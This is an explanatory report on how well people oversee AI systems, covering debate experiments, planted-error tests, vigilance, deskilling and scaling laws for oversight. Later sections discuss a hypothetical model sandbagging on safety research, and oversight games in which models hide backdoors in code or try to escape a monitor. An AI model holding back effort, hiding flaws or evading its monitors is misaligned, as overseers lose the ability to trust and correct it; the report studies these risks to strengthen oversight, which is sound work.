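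The researchers then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Before talking to it, they got 55% right. Afterwards they got 71% right, less than the 75% they would have got by copying its answers.

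Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing both arguments did clearly help on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and each participant had only one such question, but Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024 with AI models as the judges.

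Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a correction rate of 38%, but not all of these corrections came from good oversight. In 20 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, and in a dozen others participants had misclicked, already knew the answer, looked it up against the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's mistakes, participants noticed that the model had contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. This is a real skill, but it would be less useful against a model whose mistakes are consistent, and probably useless against one that lies well.

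### Twenty minutes of research

People in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not use the web. In a second experiment, *Confirmation bias* paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions each. For each one, they read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. They got 74% right, and the model was again right on 75%.

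Half of the freelancers also had AI-written suggestions for what to look up. They did no better, at 73%, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful.

On average, people's research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although they had recorded their own estimate before seeing it. A wrong answer about a contract might rest on four statements, three of them true. Someone who looks up the three true ones will find the model right each time, and may never check the false one, which decides the case.

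Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web without seeing the model's answer. They got 73% right, about as well as the 106 people who saw it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, but two others did very badly. With so few people, the high scores could easily be luck.

Web evidence improved accuracy in the fact-checking study, but not here. The studies differ in many ways, including the difficulty of the questions and who did the searching. But the freelancers, unlike the fact-checkers who benefited, had a conclusion in mind before they looked at any evidence. The fact-checkers who saw the same quotations together with a verdict did not clearly benefit either.

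### Two advisers instead of one

If people tend to confirm a single answer when they are shown one, showing them a case for each side might help. Debate between models does this. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for a randomly chosen answer and the judge can question it. The consultant is therefore wrong about half the time.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better with two such debaters than with one consultant. Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge in 2024, but used language models as the debaters. As supporters of debate would hope, judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but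 less accurate when a lone consultant, with no opponent to rebut it, was more persuasive.

AI-written critiques, which point out flaws in work without arguing for a different answer, have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues report that a critic built in 2024 by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

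More recent experiments have looked at judges who start with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims, for example that home-made cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either.

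| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single adviser, mainly harmed judges who began with the correct answer. When the consultant argued against that answer, these judges kept it only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptical judges also improved with debate, but debate's advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

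However, a consultant who is wrong half the time is a fairly easy baseline to beat. A capable model that argues for the answer it favours will usually be right, so a judge who simply agrees with it will do well. *Confirmation bias* used this harder baseline and reported no known published test, as of 2025, in which a method of this kind had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model. Debate may well be safer than listening to a single persuasive adviser, but that doesn't make it better than trusting a capable model's answer.

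One of the ten displays in the fact-checking study was a sort of debate, in which one full AI report argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't. This display caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Raters were right 64.9% of the time. Jain and colleagues point out that it had twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it. They also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

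### When the AI is the better judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the newest large experiment, in which the debaters had no hidden text. It involved 507 people in several arrangements, with Claude Opus 4.5 debating both sides. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while after a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

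A rise of 16 points is large, but the judges started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, and after the debate they were still not far above it. The researchers had made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, so there was a lot to correct.

The judges' confidence was more useful than their average accuracy suggests. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time. Combining several judges' separate verdicts by vote also helped, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving confident votes more weight raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing, so an organisation could count their votes without holding a meeting.

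The paper's title is accurate but could mislead readers about who judged better. When the researchers gave AI judges no initial false beliefs, the commercial models they tried were right at least about 85% of the time before any debate. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%. People gained more from the debates than most of these models did but still ended up far less accurate. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training.

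Rahman and colleagues also compared human judges with AI judges instructed to imitate people of various backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, the AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy and the human judges reached 70.1%. A developer who wanted only accurate verdicts on these questions would have had no reason to hire people. The reason to hire them would have to be that they are less likely than AI judges to share the debaters' faults or cooperate with them, which neither experiment measured.

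*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a side presented its case moved human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Judges who explained their verdicts with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges.

### Missing facts and difficult reasoning

Most of the good results for debate come from cases where the debaters had information the judge lacked. In the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the COVID-19 experiment, the debaters had reference sources for each claim, and the judges heard about them through the arguments. When Kenton and colleagues let AI judges see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

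This matters because an overseer can fall behind a model either by having too little time to read its output or by being unable to judge what they read. If a coding agent leaves a log of 10,000 lines and a reviewer has ten minutes, two debaters who have read the whole log could each point to the twenty lines that best support their side, and the reviewer could read all forty. Overseers do face this problem, and it is much like the hidden-text experiments. But if the agent leaves a three-page proof, the reviewer can read every line and still not see which step fails.

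The evidence that debate helps people with the second problem is much weaker. The mirror-life experiment had no hidden text, but the debaters knew facts that the judges didn't, and its researchers attribute the difficulty to specialised content, not long chains of reasoning. The law questions in *Confirmation bias* came somewhat closer to this problem, but arguments for both answers brought no clear overall gain. These experiments hardly tested whether debaters can narrow a hard dispute to a step that a judge can check, because their debates were too short and mostly about facts.

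The quotations in the fact-checking study also supplied facts. They worked because a sentence about strawberries is easy to judge once someone finds the right two numbers. A quotation will help less when a reviewer must decide whether an experimental design is sound, or whether a change to a program will cause problems a year later.

### What to put on the screen

When a review depends on facts, an organisation should probably show its reviewers quotations with links, leave out the AI checker's verdict, and send them only the items on which the AI is unsure. This arrangement has the best evidence, at least for reviewers new to the work. Where a short quotation can't settle the matter, showing reviewers an argument for each side seems safer than showing them an argument for only one, especially if they would have been right on their own. If reviewers must see a verdict, adding a confidence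 score offers little protection.

A display can hide a second AI's opinion of an answer, but it can rarely hide the verdict implied by the answer itself. Jain and colleagues could keep the checking AI's opinion from the raters because a different AI had written the sentence being checked. The raters still saw that sentence, which asserted that something was true. Similarly, a reviewer who looks at an agent's finished code knows that the agent has submitted it as finished. *Confirmation bias* describes the same difficulty with a model that says it is safe, since the person checking it may expect a generally accurate model to be right about that too.

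Every display in the fact-checking study slowed people down, and the search results on their own slowed them most. In the round that led to 91.3%, raters got through about 15 sentences an hour. With six or so ratings for each of the 280 uncertain sentences, the work took roughly 120 hours. It produced about 70 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, which is around an hour and three quarters of work for each one.

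The debates about COVID-19 took about 11 minutes each and raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, so each extra correct verdict took roughly two hours and forty minutes of judging. The freelancers spent 20 minutes on each question and did no better than if they had copied the model's answers. Spending over two hours to prevent one mistake is well worth it if the mistake would put a dangerous model on the market, but not if it would only misstate the vitamin C content of a strawberry.

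## Test the overseer with wrong advice, and again after long use

If a model is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything it does will also be right 99 times out of 100, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they checked the work. To find out whether they can catch mistakes, someone has to include known mistakes in what they review.

### Planting errors

A tester can damage some items of work known to be good and mix them with undamaged ones. The share of damaged items that the reviewer stops directly measures the correction rate. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked much like this. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries, and suggest that when a reviewer misses one, the organisation give them a break, different work or more training. The tester also has to count how much good work the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything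 will catch every planted error.

Planting errors partly solves the problem of not knowing where a model's work is wrong. Even if nobody on the staff could have written a model's 2,000-line payments program, a tester who changes one line so that it charges customers twice knows that line is wrong. But testers can plant only the kinds of mistakes they can think of, and a superhuman model may make others.

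Showing that a reviewer is reliable also takes many planted errors. A reviewer who misses 14% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 20 errors rules out only miss rates above 14% at the 95% confidence level.

| Planted errors, all caught | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

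(For n errors the formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.)

Anthropic's 1,053 testers each saw one planted command. That is plenty for measuring the group, but it reveals almost nothing about any one tester.

The test should also resemble the kind of oversight the person will do. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of AI agents into auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent as it works. Someone who finds planted errors in a finished report may still miss them in a log that scrolls past as the agent runs.

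### Doctors with a failing AI

Most planted-error tests use an AI that is occasionally wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI gradually breaks. Its 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

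The researchers had written the AI's answers. They were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last set, the on-screen picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, which gave the doctors another clue that something was wrong.

The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. At the start they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than doctors working without it. Unaided doctors' accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings weren't getting harder.

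The AI was wrong about every recording in the last set, so the 58% is also the doctors' correction rate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Earlier tests gave similar results. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2004 study of mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice 33% to 48% of the time. In a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues, doctors reading electrocardiograms were far less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. Skill doesn't necessarily help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer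 aid.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for this and similar techniques that make people think about the case instead of just accepting the advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, compared with showing people the AI's advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

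Schlicker and colleagues expected the technique to help their doctors too. Half the doctors classified each recording themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Overall, the two groups did about equally well. In the last set, the doctors who had decided first were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, we can't safely conclude that deciding first does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

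The doctors who decided first evidently abandoned many correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment, although those answers got no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

That would have been a reasonable response to what they knew. Take a doctor who is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. The doctor should expect to disagree with it on

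0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 27%

of recordings. The AI would be right in eight out of nine of those disagreements (0.24 out of 0.27), so the doctor would usually be right to give way.

But if the AI is wrong every time, the same doctor will disagree with it on 75% of recordings. Seven or eight disagreements in ten consecutive recordings should be enough to show that the AI has broken, though a single one is not. A busy doctor is unlikely to keep count, but a hospital that stores doctors' first answers could do it automatically. So having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer may be worth the extra time even if it doesn't improve their final answers. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to notice such failures.

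The trial doesn't settle whether cognitive forcing works. It took place in a quiet room, with one narrow task and an AI whose accuracy collapsed within 40 cases. The accuracy always fell in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last set, so the researchers can't separate their effects. Buçinca and colleagues tested several forms of cognitive forcing, and a different form might have suited these doctors better. But an organisation shouldn't assume that a reviewer is independent just because they wrote down an answer first.

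### The same mistake with a different label

Reviewers may treat a mistake differently depending on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told a random group of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI had.

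When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if they thought the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let a strict AI's marks stand because it seems competent. But they asked teachers for their opinion of the grader only after the teachers had given their own marks, so some may have been justifying those marks. The label's effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but not among teachers who were older, had no postgraduate degree or were less confident with technology. The differences between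 groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that people who are confident with technology are better at overseeing it.

The AI label is also only part of the problem. The 5 was 3 points away from the fair mark, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it removed only about half of that error. They had a checklist and no known reason to hurry. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the 5, though no group marked the same work without seeing the 5.

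A tester who planted only generous marks would have found no problem with the AI label. Tests of an AI monitor's reviewers should therefore include both harmless conduct that the monitor flags and harmful conduct that it clears.

### Experts who don't notice the agent's influence

The teachers' task had a right answer, but much of an expert's work is choosing between reasonable options. An analyst may have to decide, for example, whether to measure a farm's productivity by its harvest or its income. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* tested the common assumption that experts who use AI agents still make these choices themselves, using 50 specialists in working out causes from data.

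In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), each specialist spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. They had to estimate the benefits of an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. They faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour in each. The agent had to argue honestly for that option and switch if the data clearly supported the other. The specialists didn't know about the coin toss.

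They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If its opinion had made no difference, they would have done so about half the time. Taking a side beforehand gave them little protection, since they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option.

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had a much smaller effect, about 17 points, which could be due to chance. Its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. If the result holds up, an organisation that lets an agent choose the methods and leaves only the final decision to a person may keep little control over what is recommended.

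None of these specialists necessarily made a mistake. When two options are equally good, taking a colleague's suggestion saves time and makes the decision no worse. Taking a model's suggestion becomes a problem if thousands of analysts use the same model, because its tendencies would then decide the same questions everywhere. It is also a problem if the employer counts the specialist's agreement as a second opinion.

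The specialists' accounts didn't reveal the influence. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter reports a similar pattern among estate agents, whose valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it.

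The study was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to disappear. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), which presents the study, treats it as a question about human oversight. The study shows that asking overseers whether they used their own judgement isn't a good test of whether they did. Varying the advice at random, as this study did, is a better test, and it works even where nobody knows the right answer.

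### Errors that hardly ever happen

Most of these tests contain far more errors than real work does. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. After the first half hour, they missed more of the jumps. Later research on vigilance has mostly studied this kind of decline.

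People miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, even when they aren't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task much like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always no, so they gave up searching sooner.

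A test in which every tenth item is wrong will therefore overstate how well a reviewer catches mistakes in real work, where only one item in a thousand is wrong. Making the test realistic takes a lot of reviewer time. With one planted error in every hundred items, a reviewer has to read 2,000 items to see 20 errors, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes an item.

Airports deal with this by testing screeners constantly. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. This measures the screener's performance on the job, makes targets less rare, and gives screeners the feedback on outcomes that most experiments with decision aids lack. The same approach could work for people who review AI output, as long as the planted outputs can't take effect even if a reviewer approves them.

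Approval can also turn into a habit. In *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*, Vidmar (2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and describes the approvals as a reflex. Anthropic's more recent figure is slightly higher. Mitchell and colleagues suggest some warning signs. A reviewer may spend less and less time on each item while approving just as many, spend no longer on complicated items than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information about high-stakes items.

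These signs are ambiguous, because reviewers also get faster as they get better. The radiologists who checked an AI's reports of blood clots came to reject fewer of them, and planting false reports could have shown whether they were getting better or checking less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows the software is timing them can leave a page open for a minute before clicking "approve".

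Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that hospitals can't rely on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe. Vigilance declines so reliably in experiments that it seems unfair to treat a missed error as the doctor's personal failing.

### After months with the AI

An overseer who passes a test in their first week may fail it a year later. Bainbridge's irony of automation is that a reliable machine leaves its operator badly prepared for its failures, and this gets worse over generations. She pointed out that many operators of automated plants in her day had learned to run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that people who use AI agents from the start may never learn the work well enough to check it.

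The best-known evidence from medicine is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors had begun to use an AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the fall. But if the AI was the cause, a fall of this size would matter a great deal to patients.

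Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers who say they feel distant from the code they have to review, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people catch fewer errors. Practice can also help, as it did for the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues, but they kept judging the evidence themselves, which gave them much more practice than someone gets from only approving finished work.

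Ordinary performance figures can hide a loss of skill. *Position* (2026), which argues for a minimum level of human understanding, points out that AI help can improve people's work while reducing their understanding of it. They can still stop the system, but they gradually lose the knowledge of when to do so.

To check whether long use of an AI makes people worse at overseeing it, an employer could test them before they start using it and again every few months. Each test would include planted errors and some work without the AI. If someone catches fewer planted errors but still works well without the AI, they have probably stopped paying attention, and shorter shifts might help. If their work without the AI has also become worse, they need practice.

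Mitchell and colleagues propose both remedies and many others. They call for regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between tasks. Reviewers would get related actions in batches instead of one at a time, and software would handle checks that need no judgement. Before an important approval, the system might prompt the reviewer to say what assumption it rests on. The reviewer also shouldn't benefit if the work goes through, or have a target for how much of it to approve. This requirement is easy to neglect, because a programmer who reviews their own agent's code usually wants to finish the job.

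They don't claim that any one of these measures is enough. There is little evidence that some of them protect against AI errors, and the one that Schlicker and colleagues tested, committing to an answer first, didn't work in their study. Measures that don't depend on the reviewer's attention at the time, such as breaks, separate roles and planted errors, perhaps look most promising. A tired reviewer may click through a question about assumptions as quickly as the approval.

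Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for the user to read, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. Their prediction is plausible, and regular tests would show whether it is right.

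If they are right, the damage could spread from the reviewer to the model, because developers sometimes train models on users' approvals. A tired reviewer approves whatever is short, confident and easy to skim, and training on those approvals would lead the model to produce more of it. Later reviewers would then have even less reason to stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop that no one has measured, and suggest that developers check approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

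### A model that doesn't try

In the cases so far, the AI has either made honest mistakes or argued openly for an option. A model might also do less than it could without saying so. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model completes 16% of the graded items in a set of hard coding tasks when told that they are research to make models more capable, but only 10% when told that the same tasks are safety research.

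A human reviewer would probably miss this, even with perfect attention. The model fails on 84% of the items when it works normally and 90% when it holds back, so failure is the usual result either way. Imagine a reviewer who thinks it equally likely that the model is working normally or holding back. After seeing it fail on one item, they should raise the probability that it is holding back from 50% to only

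0.90 / (0.90 + 0.84) = 51.7%.

A tester would need roughly 490 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 16%, assuming the items are independent. A reviewer who reads one piece of work at a time can't make that comparison.

Experiments with accidental errors test whether people spot a mistake put in front of them, so they can't measure how well people deal with a model that holds back. Everything such a model writes may be correct, but worse than what it could have produced. To notice, the overseer needs to know what the model could have done, which is hard if the model is better at the work than they are.

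Such experiments also use the AI's score when working alone to measure its ability. If the model was holding back, that score is too low, and a person may seem to add something by doing work the model could have done itself. If a model's effort depends on how someone describes the task, a good record on ordinary work is weak evidence about its work on safety.

Testers could tell a model to do poor work and see whether reviewers notice, but a model that follows such an instruction may behave differently from one that holds back without being told to. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving agents tasks that can't be completed, such as summarising a file that no longer exists, to see whether they admit it. This tests whether a model admits failure when failure is certain, but not whether a model that reports failure on a difficult task could have succeeded.

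## Judge whether the result will hold for more capable models

A planted-error test measures how well a reviewer copes with the current model. Developers release stronger models every few months, so an organisation whose reviewers are useful today needs some idea of how long they will stay useful.

### The break-even point

Suppose a person has the final say over a model's answers. They help when they correct its mistakes and do harm when they overrule it although it was right. Let a be the model's accuracy, q the correction rate, and f the share of the model's right answers that the person wrongly overrules. For each answer the model gives, the person corrects (1 − a)·q mistakes on average and spoils a·f right answers. The final say is therefore worth having only if a missed mistake costs more than

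k = a·f / ((1 − a)·q)

times as much as a wrongful overruling.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. Unaided people corrected 36.7% of its errors and overruled 23.7% of its right answers, so k was about 1.2. Their oversight was therefore worth having if a missed mistake was more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful overruling. But suppose the same people, with the same q and f, oversee more accurate models.

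| Model's accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 127 | 155 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 37 | 213 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 4 | 235 | 64 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 237 | 645 |

The people in the bottom row are as good at their job as those in the top row, but they have far fewer mistakes to find and far more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

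The formula for k multiplies the odds that the model is right, a/(1 − a), by f/q, which describes the person. Between 65.3% and 99% accuracy, the odds rise from about 2 to 99, so people would have to become roughly fifty times more selective to stay as useful as before. The help that Shi and colleagues tested did not make people nearly that selective. At 99% accuracy, k would be about 79 for the raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, and about 50 for those who worked through smaller questions with Gemini.

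### Why the rates will change

The figure of 64 depends on q and f staying the same as the model improves, which is unlikely. A better model probably stops making easy mistakes first, and people are best at catching those, so q would fall. If q fell to 10% while f stayed the same, k at 99% accuracy would rise to about 235.

The share of right answers that people overrule, f, could rise or fall as models become more capable. People who get used to a reliable model tend to overrule it less, as the radiologists did with the AI that found blood clots, and this lowers f but may also lower q. But a very capable model's right answers may look wrong to a less capable person. A strong chess program sometimes gives up a piece for an advantage that appears fifteen moves later, and a club player who could overrule it would take the move back.

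Leaving right answers alone can matter more in an overseer than catching mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches only one mistake in ten but wrongly overrules only one right answer in a thousand. When the model is 99% accurate, the reviewer's k is about 1, so, ignoring their salary, they are worth having almost regardless of how harmful the errors are. The no-free-lunch theorem makes an exception for a judge who steps in only when certain, and this example shows the exception's practical value. A test with planted errors could show whether a particular reviewer's certainty is reliable enough.

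An organisation can also reduce the harm from wrongly overruling a model. If an objection sends the model's answer to a second reviewer instead of replacing it, a mistaken objection causes some delay but leaves the correct answer in place.

### Large k and rare disasters

Even a k of 64 is plausible for some kinds of work. Suppose that blocking a harmless command wastes two minutes of a programmer's time. Most of the agent's bad commands take ten minutes to undo, but one in a hundred wipes a database and takes 400 hours to repair. The average bad command then wastes about 250 minutes, or 125 times as much as a wrongful block, so the reviewer is worth having at 99% accuracy.

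But nearly all of that benefit comes from preventing wiped databases. A reviewer who catches 36.7% of ordinary bad commands and none of the disastrous ones saves about 10 minutes per command caught. That is five times the time lost to a wrongful block, far below the ratio of 64. An organisation that justifies its reviewers by the disasters they might prevent needs to measure q on disasters, or on planted errors that resemble them, because the correction rate for everyday mistakes could be very misleading.

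### Oversight as a contest

There is little direct evidence about how q changes as models pull ahead of their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the question with games between language models, using the Elo system from chess. Players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. The weaker player's expected score is

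1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

Equal players each have a 50% chance of winning. The weaker player's chance is 24% with a gap of 200 points, 9% with 400 points, and 1% with 800 points.

Each game had an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers tried to work out which other player was secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decided which of two debaters was right. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a flaw in a program and another inspected it. In Wargames, a model tried to escape from a fictional AI company while a monitor tried to stop it. A third model narrated the events and decided whether the first had escaped.

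The researchers rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, then compared these ratings with its general ability. They measured general ability by the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap in these scores means that people prefer the higher-scoring model about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | Overseer's estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
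|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so a 10% success rate in those may take more skill than 51.7% in Debate.

Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from lines fitted to the results, and assumed that the overseers could work in stages. At each stage, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Smaller capability gaps are easier to oversee, but every stage has to succeed. The table gives results for the most successful number of stages, so overseeing the strongest model in one step could do no better and would often do worse.

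All the overseers were models, so the percentages aren't forecasts of how people would do. Many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a human programmer, while few people could follow a hundred games of Mafia without getting tired. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and played villains only because they were instructed to. The finding that the rules of the game matter a great deal may still carry over. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the opponent more, though mostly because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. A developer who can choose how oversight happens should look for arrangements like Debate and Wargames, where extra capability helps the overseer most.

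Working in stages also limits the person at the start of the chain to checking the weakest model. All later oversight depends on models checking other models.

### Chess after the computers won

Chess has had superhuman machines for longer than almost any other skilled activity. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If people stopped being useful as soon as machines were better, human-computer teams would have had no advantage over computers alone after that.

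Teams of humans and computers did well at chess for years. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, and two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was in knowing which program to consult about each position and which lines to have it examine more deeply.

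In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program that ran on a commercially available computer. But in a 2014 freestyle tournament, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016), teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42. The two groups may not have played the same number of games, so the totals can't be read as a match score, but they suggest that people could still add something to a computer's play seventeen years after Deep Blue's victory.

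Teams had probably lost most of this advantage by the late 2010s, though no single event marks its end. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and most events allow programs, the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. Jon Edwards won the title in 2022, so some players evidently still use their programs better than others. But all the finalists were people with computers and no computer played alone, so the results don't show whether the people improved on their programs.

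The draws could also have occurred because chess between perfect players is probably a draw, so even a brilliant human partner can't turn a nearly perfect program's games into wins. Engels and colleagues call this saturation, and give the example of two superintelligent players who always tie at noughts and crosses. Oversight of language models is mostly far from saturation, since there is no obvious limit to how good a research plan or a computer program can be.

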